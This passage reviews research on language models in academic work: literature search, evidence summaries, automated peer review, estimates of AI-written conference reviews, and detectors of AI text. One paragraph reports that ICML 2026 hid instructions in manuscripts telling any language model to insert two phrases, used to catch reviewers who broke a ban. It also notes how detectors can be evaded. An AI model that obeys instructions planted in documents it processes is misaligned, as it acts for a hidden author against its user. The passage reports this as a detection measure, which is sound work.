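A systematic review tries to find all the studies on a narrow question, so Elicit's eight papers are too few. Researchers usually write a Boolean query, which joins search terms with AND and OR, and run it on databases such as PubMed. In *Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query for Systematic Review Literature Search?*, Wang, Scells and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write such queries for published reviews and checked what PubMed returned.

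For a search, precision is the share of retrieved papers that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant papers retrieved. The table gives averages for 72 reviews of diagnostic tests.

| Query | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The review authors' own | 2.1% | 83% |
| ChatGPT, one-sentence prompt | 5.4% | 13% |
| ChatGPT, longer prompt with an example query | 7.5% | 50% |
| ChatGPT, revising the review authors' query | 8.0% | 51% |
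| ChatGPT, revising a very broad automatic query | 4.6% | 81% |

At these rates, if there were 100 relevant papers, the review authors' query would find 83 of them among about 4,000 results. ChatGPT's query from the one-sentence prompt would return only about 240 results, but it would miss 87 of the relevant papers. Wang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's queries suit rapid reviews, which trade completeness for speed. A recall of 13% seems too low even for a rapid review, and the one-sentence prompt is probably the closest to what an inexperienced user would write.

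In the last row, ChatGPT did much better when it narrowed a query generated by another program. That query had found 91% of the relevant papers, but also thousands of irrelevant ones. ChatGPT's version kept most of the relevant papers and had almost the same recall as the review authors' search, with about twice the precision. ChatGPT was better at narrowing a search that was too broad than at thinking of all the terms a search should include.

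ChatGPT also invented search terms. PubMed indexes papers with a fixed vocabulary of Medical Subject Headings, or MeSH terms, and 55% of the MeSH terms in the queries Wang and colleagues examined had the right form but did not exist. The researchers found no strong link between a query's share of invented terms and its performance, but they did not test the effect of correcting the terms.

Results also varied from run to run. In one experiment on a second set of reviews, the researchers led ChatGPT through four steps, starting from a relevant paper. With a well-chosen paper, average recall rose from 13% to 52%. But on some topics, recall ranged from 0% to 100% across runs with the same paper. Authors can still publish the query they used so that others can repeat the search, but ChatGPT may not write the same query again.

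The test favoured ChatGPT in one respect, because the researchers discarded queries with formatting errors and generated new ones, which an ordinary user would have to know to do. But the lists of relevant papers came from the original searches, which put ChatGPT at a disadvantage. If its query found a relevant paper that the original search had missed, the test counted that paper as irrelevant.

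### One trial and many trials

In *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023) had people with medical training judge summaries by text-davinci-003. The first part of the study resembles Elicit's task of summarising one abstract at a time. The researchers chose 100 randomised trials published after the model's release, so that the trials could not have been in its training data. Three experts rated a technical and a plain-language summary of each trial.

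The experts found most of the summaries coherent, useful and faithful to the main results. Omissions were more common than errors, and most of each were minor. The most frequent omission was the number of participants, which the technical summaries left out for 41 articles. The plain-language summaries had fewer omissions than the technical ones but slightly more errors.

In the second part, the researchers asked the model for an overall conclusion from several trials. They took 50 reviews from the Cochrane Library, a collection of systematic reviews in medicine, and gave the model the abstracts of the trials each review covered. About 41% of the sets of abstracts were too long for the model, so the team had it summarise each abstract separately, then asked it for a conclusion about the review's topic based on all the summaries.

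Three other experts found that most of the conclusions followed from the individual summaries, but that fewer than half of them agreed with the conclusion of the Cochrane review. The model also reported a benefit more often than the Cochrane reviews did. A plausible reason is that it copied heavily from trial abstracts, which often present a treatment favourably, whereas reviewers weigh each claim against the size and quality of the study. In over 70% of the summaries, at least a quarter of the sentences closely copied the abstracts.

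One of Shaib and colleagues' examples of copying also seems to contain a serious error. An abstract reports that fetal breathing movements fell by 85% after mothers received betamethasone. The generated summary attributes the 85% fall to a different drug, dexamethasone, and calls it a "beneficial effect". Shaib and colleagues list the pair to show how similar the wording is and do not comment on the change of drug.

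The comparison with Cochrane was somewhat unfair to the model, because Cochrane authors read full papers and assess their risk of bias, whereas the model was given only its own summaries of the abstracts. It is unclear how much of the disagreement came from poor reasoning and how much from missing information. Elicit users in 2022 faced the same limitation if they drew conclusions from its one-sentence takeaways.

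### Users, and reviews that used a model

All the figures on Elicit's users come from its developer. In August 2022, Ought's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on a forum, reported that more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit and about 10,000 used it each month. In early 2024, Singapore Management University's libraries reported 200,000 monthly users. Neither figure separates researchers from students and other visitors, or shows how many users relied on Elicit for a published paper.

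Ought also reported that users said Elicit saved them one to two hours a week. People who found it useless had presumably stopped using it and so were not asked. Ought had not yet formally evaluated how much Elicit helped.

Research on automating reviews grew much faster than the number of reviews that reported using a model. Scherbakov, Hubig and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of Large Language Models (LLM) as a tool in literature*, searched four databases in June 2024 and found 172 relevant studies, 126 of which used GPT models. Only 26 of the 172 were reviews produced with a language model's help, and the other 146 described or tested methods.

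The studies concentrated on a few stages of the work:

| Stage | Studies |
|---|---|
| Searching for publications | 60 |
| Extracting data | 54 |
| Screening titles and abstracts | 43 |
| Summarising the evidence | 32 |
| Drafting the text | 22 |

For data extraction, the GPT models had an average precision of 83% and an average recall of 86%. In screening, they were right 77% of the time, compared with 81% for models in the older BERT family. These averages combine different topics, models and definitions of a correct answer, so they give only a rough idea of performance. A third of the studies reported no scores and judged the results qualitatively.

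The count of 26 reviews made with a model is probably too low. The search combined terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM" with terms for types of review, so it could easily miss a review that mentioned ChatGPT only in the acknowledgements, and it could not identify a review that did not disclose using a model. Even so, 26 is very small compared with the 2,665 scoping reviews, one type of literature review, published in 2020 alone.

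Scherbakov and colleagues also used language models for their own review. GPT-4o helped screen the papers and extract the data, with people checking its work, and ChatGPT drafted the results section. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that performance scores were extracted less accurately than the other data, which is another reason to treat the averages with caution.

### The ten-year forecast and the tools of 2026

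Byun and Stuhlmüller also described what language models might do for researchers by 2032. They expected search by meaning to replace search by keyword, and summaries to suit the reader's background. A researcher might run a "laboratory" of AI assistants that pass tasks to one another and check the results. Some assistants would do work now given to interns, and others would be more expert than the researcher.

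Four years later, much of the simpler part of this exists. Elicit says it became an independent company in September 2023 with $9 million in funding. The 2022 version returned eight papers, while the current one can assess up to 500 for a report or systematic review and explain why each is or isn't relevant, though Elicit warns that this may take several minutes. The tool also writes literature reviews of ten or more pages and can track new research on a topic. In September 2026, Elicit added shared projects in which an AI agent answers a team's questions, prioritizing papers the team has collected.

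Models can also process much more of each paper than GPT-3 could. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* (2026), researchers gave an OpenAI model complete articles as PDFs, with supplementary files where necessary. Longer inputs should prevent many of the omissions that Reppert's team traced to the choice of a single paragraph, but they don't ensure that the model weighs conflicting trials as an expert would. Elicit still presents its search as a supplement to a systematic review's search protocol.

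Byun and Stuhlmüller worried that models might become good enough to speed up writing but not to evaluate evidence. Pressure to publish would then reward researchers who used them to produce weak papers quickly, at the expense of those who took more time. They also expected models trained mostly on English text to favour Western research and topics that were already famous. A search tool could strengthen that bias by ranking the same well-known papers first, even if it invented no references. Ought tried to limit this bias by not ranking papers higher for being cited more often, but Elicit could still find only what was in Semantic Scholar.

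## Experiments with reviewing and feedback on manuscripts

Researchers published very little about GPT models as reviewers before March 2023. The main sources are a short account of one computer scientist's habits and an essay whose authors tried a few prompts in ChatGPT. In another case, the sleep-deprivation review, text-davinci-003 suggested improvements to its own draft. The most developed reviewing system of the period used a different company's model, and the first systematic tests of GPT models came later in 2023.

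An author may want comments on a draft, a referee may want help with a report, and an editor may want a program that writes whole reviews. An author can ignore a bad comment, so it does little harm. But if a referee repeats it in a report, someone else's paper may be rejected. The referee also has no right to share the manuscript.

### Comments on an author's own abstract

Hafsteinn Einarsson, a computer scientist at the University of Iceland, used GPT-3 to get feedback on the abstracts of his papers. *Could AI help you to write your next paper?* describes an example he showed at a conference in June 2022. Some suggestions were useless because they told him to add information the abstract already contained. A more helpful one was to "make the research question more explicit at the beginning of the abstract". Einarsson said that authors find it hard to see flaws in their own text, so they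 must either leave it for two weeks or get somebody else to read it. He said GPT-3 could be that reader.

The helpful suggestion would suit many abstracts, so GPT-3 could have produced it without using anything specific to the research. That matters little to an author, who can tell in seconds whether it applies. Most papers were too long for GPT-3's context length, but an abstract fit easily, so this kind of feedback covered a study's presentation and not its methods. The article doesn't report how many of the suggestions Einarsson adopted.

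### A system that wrote whole reviews

Yuan, Liu and Neubig made the main earlier attempt at a full review in *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?* (2021). They named only two predecessors, one of which had produced fake reviews by swapping terms and reordering sentences. Their system, ReviewAdvisor, used BART, the Facebook model that also did well at writing titles.

The team collected 28,119 reviews of 8,877 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, two large machine learning conferences. (In computer science, conferences review full papers, much as journals do.) Students marked which parts of 1,000 reviews dealt with originality, soundness, clarity and five other aspects. The team then trained a second model on these labels to mark the rest.

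BART could take in 1,024 tokens and the papers averaged about 6,800 words, so a program had to choose extracts. The team tried three selections:

1. the introduction alone
2. sentences from the whole paper that contained words such as "propose", chosen to make the vocabulary as varied as possible
3. the same kind of sentences together with the abstract

For each selection, they trained one model only to write the review and another to also predict which aspect each token belonged to, giving six systems in total. People then judged the reviews of 28 papers on every measure except aspect coverage, which a program calculated on a larger test set.

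| Measure | Human reviews | The six systems |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the final decision (−100 to 100) | 30 | −38 to −12 |
| Aspects covered | 50% | 50% to 64% |
| Criticisms that came with a reason | 98% | 98% to 100% |
| Reasons that were valid | 76% | 33% to 44% |
| Accuracy of the summary | 91% | 70% to 93% |

In the first row, a review scores 100 if its recommendation matches the conference's decision, −100 if it contradicts it and 0 if it is neutral. The systems contradicted the decision more often than they matched it. The comparison favors the human reviewers, since the conference based its decisions partly on their reviews, but a negative score is still poor. The rows on criticism are more worrying, because the systems nearly always gave a reason for a criticism but more than half of the reasons were invalid. An author therefore could not assume that a specific-sounding objection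 identified a real problem.

The systems also exaggerated the habits of human reviewers. "The paper is well-written and easy to follow" appeared in more than 90% of generated reviews, though only a little over 10% of the papers in the training data had a review with that sentence. The software searched for the most likely wording, which probably explains much of the increase. Generated reviews contained 0.32 questions on average, compared with 2.04 in human ones.

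Yuan and colleagues checked for bias by comparing papers they classed as having native or non-native English-speaking authors. Human reviewers rated the native group's papers higher for clarity. The system they examined narrowed this gap but was harsher than the humans on the originality of the non-native group's papers. The classification was rough because it relied on authors' names and the countries of their institutions. The two groups' papers also had different conference acceptance rates.

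The paper opens with a summary that the system wrote, which says the model "is not very good at summarizing the paper". The team found, however, that summarising was one of the things it did best. They answered the question in their title with "not yet".

*Automated scholarly paper review*, a survey from later in 2021, was more optimistic about computers taking over the reviewing workload. It found existing technology for every stage, from reading the file to writing the report. But having a program for each stage doesn't guarantee a sound review, as ReviewAdvisor's invalid criticisms show.

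Kousha and Thelwall (2024) were more cautious in *Artificial intelligence to support publishing and peer review*, a review of the field that they submitted on 13 March 2023, the day before GPT-4's release. They found that software helped editors find reviewers and sometimes screen submissions, but that its value for reviewing had not been clearly demonstrated. They called ReviewAdvisor's performance weak. They listed Yuan's paper as "another study", although it also describes ReviewAdvisor, so there was even less evidence than their list suggests.

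Kousha and Thelwall also warn that a correlation between a program's decisions and those of human reviewers may mean little. A program can get a positive correlation by rejecting papers that are too short, badly written or missing references, even if it cannot judge competent ones.

### Help for tired referees

Hosseini and Horbach (2023), in *Fighting reviewer fatigue or amplifying bias?*, considered what ChatGPT might do for referees and editors. They posted the essay on 20 February 2023 and organised it around five themes from earlier debates about peer review:

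1. **The role of reviewers.** ChatGPT could turn rough notes into a polite, well-written report.
2. **The role of editors.** Language models could help to find reviewers, screen manuscripts and draft decision letters.
3. **The function and quality of reviews.** A model could propose solutions where a referee only points out problems, but it could also make fake reviews more convincing.
4. **Reproducibility.** The same prompt can give a different answer a few weeks later.
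5. **Social and epistemic functions.** Researchers use peer review to settle what counts as good work in their field, and it is hard to foresee what happens if a model takes over part of this.

They expected overworked referees mainly to save time. A referee who no longer had to worry about grammar and phrasing could write more reviews or spend longer on a paper's methods. Editors could also invite people who knew the subject but struggled to write in English. The time saved would depend on how much of a referee's time goes into wording rather than reading and thinking, which the essay doesn't estimate.

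Hosseini and Horbach's main example of bias came from a deliberately loaded prompt. In December 2022 they asked ChatGPT for a "cynical review" of an early preprint on COVID-19 patients in Wuhan, giving it only the title, date and preprint server, not the text. ChatGPT called the preprint "yet another example of the questionable research coming out of China" and suggested that its authors had cherry-picked their data. Three weeks later, ChatGPT refused the same request, but then gave a fairly balanced list of limitations. Hosseini and Horbach took this as a sign of how quickly the system was changing. They don't comment on the sample size, which ChatGPT gave as 41 patients in the first answer and 214 in the second, so at least one figure must be wrong.

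A milder test is also less convincing than the researchers suggest. They pasted a short description of their own methods into ChatGPT and asked how well it fitted their research question. They described the result as meaningful feedback, but ChatGPT mostly repeated the description and called the methods appropriate. A referee would want to know how many prompts the "small-scale exploration" involved and how the researchers judged the answers.

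In the journal version of May 2023, Hosseini and Horbach warned that referees who paste a manuscript into a chatbot could break authors' trust that unpublished work will stay confidential, because a company may store the text or train a later model on it. ChatGPT also could not accept a whole manuscript, so a referee would have to choose which parts to paste in, and leaving out the limitations section could make the review unfair. They thought the models of the time were suitable only for improving a referee's draft, and wanted referees to disclose their prompts and which parts of the manuscript they had shared.

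The essay discusses how referees might use ChatGPT, but it has no sample of referees and no comparison of reports written with and without the model. Its claims about time savings and effects on fairness are therefore predictions.

### The first systematic tests

In *ReviewerGPT?* (June 2023), Liu and Shah tested GPT-4 on separate parts of a referee's job after it did better than other models in pilot studies. They found that asking a specific question worked better than asking for a review.

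| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Find an error deliberately put into a short paper | 7 of 13 found |
| Check a paper against questions from a conference checklist | 86.6% correct |
| Pick the better of two abstracts, one written to be clearly superior | 6 of 10 wrong |

Guessing would have got about five of the ten pairs right, so GPT-4 showed no ability to pick the better abstract. It found about half of the errors, a higher rate than human reviewers achieved in an experiment at a machine learning conference. Only one of 79 human reviews there identified an error that the organisers had planted, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). However, those reviewers had full papers and were not told to look for an error, while Liu and Shah's papers were short.

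Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, compared whole reviews by GPT-4 and human reviewers on a much larger scale. They gave GPT-4 the first 6,500 tokens of each paper and asked it to comment on the paper's significance, give reasons to accept or reject it, and suggest improvements. They then had GPT-4 list the criticisms in its own feedback and in the human reviews, and match those that made the same point. People who checked this work found the lists very accurate and the matching somewhat less accurate.

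Liang and colleagues measured overlap as the share of GPT-4's comments that one human reviewer also made, or |A ∩ B| / |A|, where A is the set of GPT-4's comments and B is the set of the reviewer's comments. They calculated the same figure for pairs of human reviewers.

| Papers | GPT-4 and a reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 3,096 papers in *Nature* journals | 31% | 29% |
| 1,709 papers submitted to ICLR | 39% | 35% |
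| ICLR papers accepted for talks | 31% | 24% |
| ICLR papers rejected | 47% | 44% |

(The abstract of the paper gives 43.80% as GPT-4's overlap on rejected papers, but in the results section this is the figure for two human reviewers.)

GPT-4 made comments specific to each paper. When the team compared its feedback with reviews of a different paper from the same journal and field, the overlap fell from 31% to 0.4%. But two reviewers can make the same mistaken comment, and the overlap is a poor measure of what GPT-4 missed. For the *Nature* journals, GPT-4 made only 32% of the points that three or more human reviewers had raised, and 11% of those that only one had raised. It was also about a tenth as likely as the human reviewers to comment on novelty, and seven times as likely to discuss the implications of the research.

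Liang's team also let 308 researchers try the system on their own papers. Of these, 57% found the feedback helpful or very helpful, and 82% found it more useful than that of at least some human reviewers, though half of this second group placed GPT-4 above only some reviewers and below many. The researchers had volunteered, which probably made them more favourable. Several complained that the comments were vague and contained little criticism of their models' design.

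These results don't carry over to the GPT models of 2022. Under the same procedure, ChatGPT's context length of about 4,000 tokens would have left room for roughly 2,300 tokens of each paper, well under half of an average ICLR paper. The choice of model also mattered, since two open models from 2023, Llama 2 and Falcon, did significantly worse than GPT-4 in Liang's later dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). In *Is LLM a Reliable Reviewer?* (2024), Zhou, Chen and Yu tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on scoring papers and writing reviews. They concluded that the models could help but made too many mistakes to be relied on.

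### Trials at conferences

Since then, conferences have tested AI on reviews used to decide which papers to accept. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly chose which reviews would receive automated feedback. A program posted suggestions on more than 20,000 reviews, about an hour after each was submitted, and only the reviewer and the conference's chairs could see them. Thakkar's team reported that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and judges who didn't know which version was which found them more informative.

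The AAAI conference added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers in its 2026 main track. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in five stages, could run code and search the web, and then criticised and revised its own draft. It reviewed all the papers in less than a day, at a cost of under $1 each. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors.

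Respondents knew which review was the AI's, and responding was voluntary. The AI reviews also gave no score or recommendation, which may have made authors more generous towards them than towards a human reviewer who had just voted to reject their paper. Indeed, authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Only 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

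Kim and colleagues ran a randomised trial at ICML 2026, a conference with 24,661 submissions. One group of reviewers could not use language models, while the other could use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge papers or draft criticism. On 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). Reviewers allowed to use the models wrote about 200 characters more, and the senior researchers overseeing the process rated the two groups' reviews equally.

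This is good evidence that permission to use AI made little difference, but weaker evidence about the effect of using it, because many reviewers ignored the rules. Pangram, a commercial detector, classed 48% of the reviews in the first group as human-written, against 35% in the second. If permission affected scores only by increasing AI use, and the detector measured that 13-point increase correctly, the interval would still allow AI use to move a score by about half a point in either direction. To study use more directly, NeurIPS has designed a 2026 experiment that randomly assigns papers to unassisted review, open-ended use of a language model or more structured use, and logs what reviewers type.

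Outside the conferences, King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts by every measure they tried. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that former journal editors and an AI judge preferred the AI reviews in most cases. King and Worthington also cite two smaller studies with conflicting results. Two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know the source of each review, rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria. But for 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, the human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's.

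Authors can now get much more than Einarsson got from GPT-3. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) describes a tool that comments on complete papers before submission. Of 733 authors surveyed at ICML, 92% said they would use it again and 31% said they had run entirely new experiments because of it. More than a third reported that it had found significant errors in their theoretical results, as did a tenth of the 124 respondents at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference. However, only 65% at ICML and 56% at STOC thought its feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in the paper. NeurIPS also offers the tool to authors and does not show its comments to reviewers.

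### How many reviews AI writes

Estimates of language model use in conference reviews vary widely, partly because they count different things. An early estimate, which Kim's team cites, is that language models had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at several computer science conferences. That method estimates a share for a whole body of text without classifying individual reviews, while the other figures below come from detectors that classify each review.

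| Reviews | Detector | Fully AI-generated | AI-edited or mixed | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026, sample of about 600 papers | EditLens (Pangram Labs) | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| The same sample | Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |
| ICML 2026, AI use banned | Pangram | 52% together | | 48% |
| ICML 2026, limited AI use allowed | Pangram | 65% together | | 35% |

The two detectors in *Sem-Detect* (2026) differ almost fivefold in how many reviews they classify as fully AI-generated, but both detect some AI use in more than half. Pangram Labs had earlier announced that AI wrote 21% of all ICLR 2026 reviews. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) argues that this figure probably misstates the extent of AI use, because the detector tends to label reviews that mix human and AI writing as fully AI-generated.

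Some independent evidence supports the detector's labels. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) identified 58 cases in which ICLR authors accused a particular reviewer of using AI, often with evidence such as invented citations. Pangram had classed 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated and only two as fully human-written. But this tests the detector only on blatant cases, and the dispute is mainly about reviews that a person wrote and a model rewrote.

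To catch reviewers who broke a ban on using AI, the organisers of ICML 2026 hid instructions in the papers sent to everyone under the ban. The instructions told any language model that read the file to include two particular phrases in its output. About 1.5% of the reviews contained both phrases, and the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers it had caught. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model.

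## Blind tests with readers and detectors

Detectors give different estimates of how many conference reviews AI writes, and nobody can settle the question while the true source of most reviews is unknown. In a blind test, researchers collect texts whose source they know and hide the source from the people or software classifying them, so that they can count the mistakes. Three teams tested human readers this way on text from GPT-3 or ChatGPT, and others have tested detectors.

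### Abstracts written by ChatGPT

For *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (2023), Gao, Howard and colleagues collected 50 abstracts from recent issues of five leading medical journals, including *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, and had ChatGPT write an abstract for each paper. The prompt gave the paper's title, the journal whose style to follow and a link, which ChatGPT could not open. The papers came out in late 2022, too late to be in ChatGPT's training text, so it had to invent the results. The team used the first output each time.

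The four readers belonged to the study team and worked in biomedical laboratories. For each paper, a coin flip decided which reader in a pair got the real abstract and which got ChatGPT's version. Each reader judged 25 abstracts, knowing that some were generated.

| | Judged original | Judged generated |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 43 | 7 |
| ChatGPT's abstracts | 16 | 34 |

The readers caught 68% of the generated abstracts and wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones. With only 50 abstracts of each kind, the 95% confidence intervals are about 54% to 79% and 7% to 26%. Accounting for differences between readers would widen them.

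When readers suspected that an abstract was generated, they described it as vague and superficial. Only 8 of the 50 generated abstracts used the journal's headings, which an editor there would probably notice. The invented sample sizes were more convincing because they tended to be larger when the real study was larger (a correlation of 0.76 on a logarithmic scale).

The test probably made ChatGPT's text easier to spot than it would be in practice. The readers were looking for generated abstracts, which referees normally don't do. ChatGPT also had little more than a title to work from, whereas a researcher would supply the results and edit the output.

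The team also tried GPT-2 Output Detector, OpenAI's program for recognising text from GPT-2. It gives each text a "fake" score between 0.02% and 99.98%. The median was 99.98% for ChatGPT's abstracts and 0.02% for the real ones. At the best cut-off, it flagged 86% of the generated abstracts and 6% of the real ones. That cut-off was only 1.46%, so the score can't be read as the probability that a text is fake. Gao and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same 100 abstracts they tested it on, which makes the result somewhat better than it would be on new ones.

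The detector gave similar scores to the generated abstracts that readers caught and the ones they missed, so people and software seem to have relied on different signs. Plagiarism checkers did not flag the generated abstracts. The median similarity on iThenticate was 27% for ChatGPT's abstracts and 100% for the originals, presumably because the originals matched their own published versions.

### Passages paraphrased by GPT-3

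In *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 reword complete passages from preprints, student theses and Wikipedia. The prompt contained examples of human paraphrases. The team generated several versions of each passage and kept one that preserved the meaning while sharing few words with the original.

Fifty people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read single passages and judged whether a machine had paraphrased them. Excluding "I don't know" answers, they were right 82% of the time for SpinnerChief, a tool that swaps words for synonyms, and 53% of the time for GPT-3, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The paper's table lists 53% as the result for scientific papers, but the more detailed results are 56% for scientific papers, 51% for theses and 53% for Wikipedia, so 53% seems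 to be the average of all three.

GPT-3 was paraphrasing a human author's content, so readers had fewer vague or invented statements to notice than in ChatGPT's abstracts. Choosing among several versions also helped. The result is weak evidence of how academics would do as readers, since participants in the whole study were 24 years old on average and the team required no degree for this task.

Another 50 people, all with degrees, and five plagiarism researchers rated the quality of passages from Wikipedia on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-3's paraphrases scored 3.9 for clarity, 3.6 for fluency and 3.7 for coherence, compared with 4.0, 4.2 and 3.8 for the originals. The paraphrases were close on clarity and coherence but clearly less fluent. The paper's abstract gives the originals' scores as GPT-3's and reports that the paraphrases scored as high as the originals.

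The plagiarism checker PlagScan did no better than chance at detecting the GPT-3 paraphrases that Wahle and colleagues tested, but the paraphrases Aydın and Karaarslan got from ChatGPT heavily matched published text. Wahle and colleagues deliberately chose paraphrases that shared few words with the originals, which probably explains much of the difference.

### GPT-3 trained on one philosopher

Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each without picking the best. Readers saw all five answers to each question and tried to identify Dennett's, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

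Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work identified Dennett's own answer 51% of the time, while the team had expected about 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well, at 48%. Participants without a background in philosophy averaged 1.20 right answers out of five, or 24%.

Random guessing would give a different accuracy in each of the three tests, so their percentages are not directly comparable. If a reader recognises the source of a share r of the texts and guesses the rest, the reader's accuracy is r + (1 − r) × c, where c is the accuracy of pure guessing, so r = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c).

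| Readers and text | Accuracy | Guessing | Share recognised (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers, SpinnerChief | 82% | 50% | 64% |
| Biomedical researchers, ChatGPT's abstracts | 77% | 50% | 54% |
| Dennett experts | 51% | 20% | 39% |
| Philosophy blog readers | 48% | 20% | 35% |
| Mechanical Turk workers, GPT-3's paraphrases | 53% | 50% | 6% |
| General participants, Dennett's answers | 24% | 20% | 5% |

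Readers are usually somewhere between knowing and guessing, so r is only a rough guide. It still shows that readers with relevant knowledge did much better than general participants on text from the GPT models, though even the Dennett experts recognised well under half of his answers.

### Passing as human and being right

A text can pass as human and still be bad scholarship. All 50 of ChatGPT's abstracts reported invented results, including the 16 that readers took for human work. The Dennett model's answers often passed for Dennett's, but Schwitzgebel and colleagues caution that it did not reliably give his views. Someone who quoted it as a source on Dennett could misrepresent him without an expert noticing.

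A text that readers or detectors judge to be machine-written isn't necessarily bad. Gao's readers mistook seven real abstracts from leading medical journals for ChatGPT's work, but their mistakes aren't evidence about the quality of the research. A paraphrase by GPT-3 can also be accurate and clear but still plagiarised.

*Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts* (2023) measures the quality of generated abstracts for 30 papers in basic biomedical research. The researchers had ChatPDF, a tool based on ChatGPT, write new abstracts from the full papers with the originals removed. Eight experts who did not know the source of each abstract rated the generated ones at 4.7 out of 10 on average and the originals at 8.1. The gap was large for abstracts written as a single block but minimal for those with four set subheadings, perhaps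 because the subheadings indicated what to include.

### How detectors work

Many detectors measure perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the text's token probabilities, the same kind of average that Reppert's team used to choose paragraphs for Elicit. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 4, which means the tokens are as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among four equally likely ones. A language model mostly writes tokens to which it assigns high probability, and a similar model tends to assign them high probability too, so generated text usually has low perplexity.

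Edward Tian, a computer science student at Princeton, published a detector called GPTZero in December 2022. According to Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden, it used GPT-2 to calculate perplexity and measured "burstiness", or variation within the text. People tend to mix predictable and surprising sentences more than models do, so if two texts have the same average perplexity, the one with less variation is more likely to be generated.

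Human writing can also have low perplexity and little variation, for example in a methods section full of standard phrases or in the work of an author with a limited English vocabulary. Users can raise the perplexity of a model's output by increasing the temperature or rewording the text.

Other detectors are classifiers, which learn from examples to tell AI-written text from human-written text. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes one that the company released on 31 January 2023. OpenAI fine-tuned a language model on pairs of texts about the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI. Matching the topics makes it harder for the classifier to rely on differences in what people and AIs write about. The classifier gives each text a score, and texts that score above a threshold chosen by OpenAI are called AI-written.

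A classifier can do well on texts like its training examples and badly on others. One measure of performance is the chance that a classifier scores a random AI text higher than a random human one, which is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's classifier reached 0.97 on its validation set but only 0.66 on a harder "challenge set". OpenAI warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, which includes many short abstracts, and that users could evade it by editing the text.

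### A competition with near-perfect scores

In 2022 the publisher Elsevier and the French computer scientist Cyril Labbé organised DAGPap22, a competition to detect generated scientific text. *Overview of the DagPap22 Shared Task on Detecting Automatically Generated Scientific Papers* (Kashnitsky, Herrmannova and colleagues, 2022) describes the data. Teams received 5,327 labelled excerpts for training and had to classify another 21,310. About 69% of the excerpts were "fake".

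The organisers supplied a simple program that classified texts only by which words they contained. Its F score on the test set was 82 out of 100, but its accuracy depended heavily on where the text came from.

| Source of the text | Label | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of abstracts by one summarising model | Fake | 100% |
| Abstracts reworded by the synonym tool Spinbot | Fake | 99% |
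| Excerpts from retracted papers in one journal | Fake | 97% |
| GPT-3, continuing an abstract's first sentence | Fake | 96% |
| GPT-Neo, a small open model, doing the same | Fake | 74% to 87% |
| Human-written texts | Real | 57% |

A publisher could not use a program that wrongly flagged 43% of human texts, whatever its F score. The best teams did far better. The winning entry, *SynSciPass* (Rosati, 2022), reached an F score of 99.6, and *Detecting Generated Scientific Papers using an Ensemble of Transformer Models* (Glazkova, 2022) reached 99.2 by combining three models.

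These scores partly reflect how the organisers built the dataset. The training and test sets contained text from the same few generators, so a detector could learn patterns specific to each one. Most of the summaries, for instance, opened with phrases such as "In this paper, the authors". The labels are also uncertain, because the organisers labelled excerpts from the retracted papers as fake without establishing that a machine had written each one.

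Rosati tested the winning detector on 2,000 other passages, half written in English by people and half translated from Spanish by Google Translate. Its F score fell to 52. Rosati then trained a detector on a wider range of generated text and reported an improvement to 65.6. But flagging every passage would score 66.7, and the new detector flagged 94.5% of the translations and nearly as many of the human passages. In another test, Rosati left text generated by the language model BLOOM out of the training data, and the F score on BLOOM's text dropped from 96 to 28.

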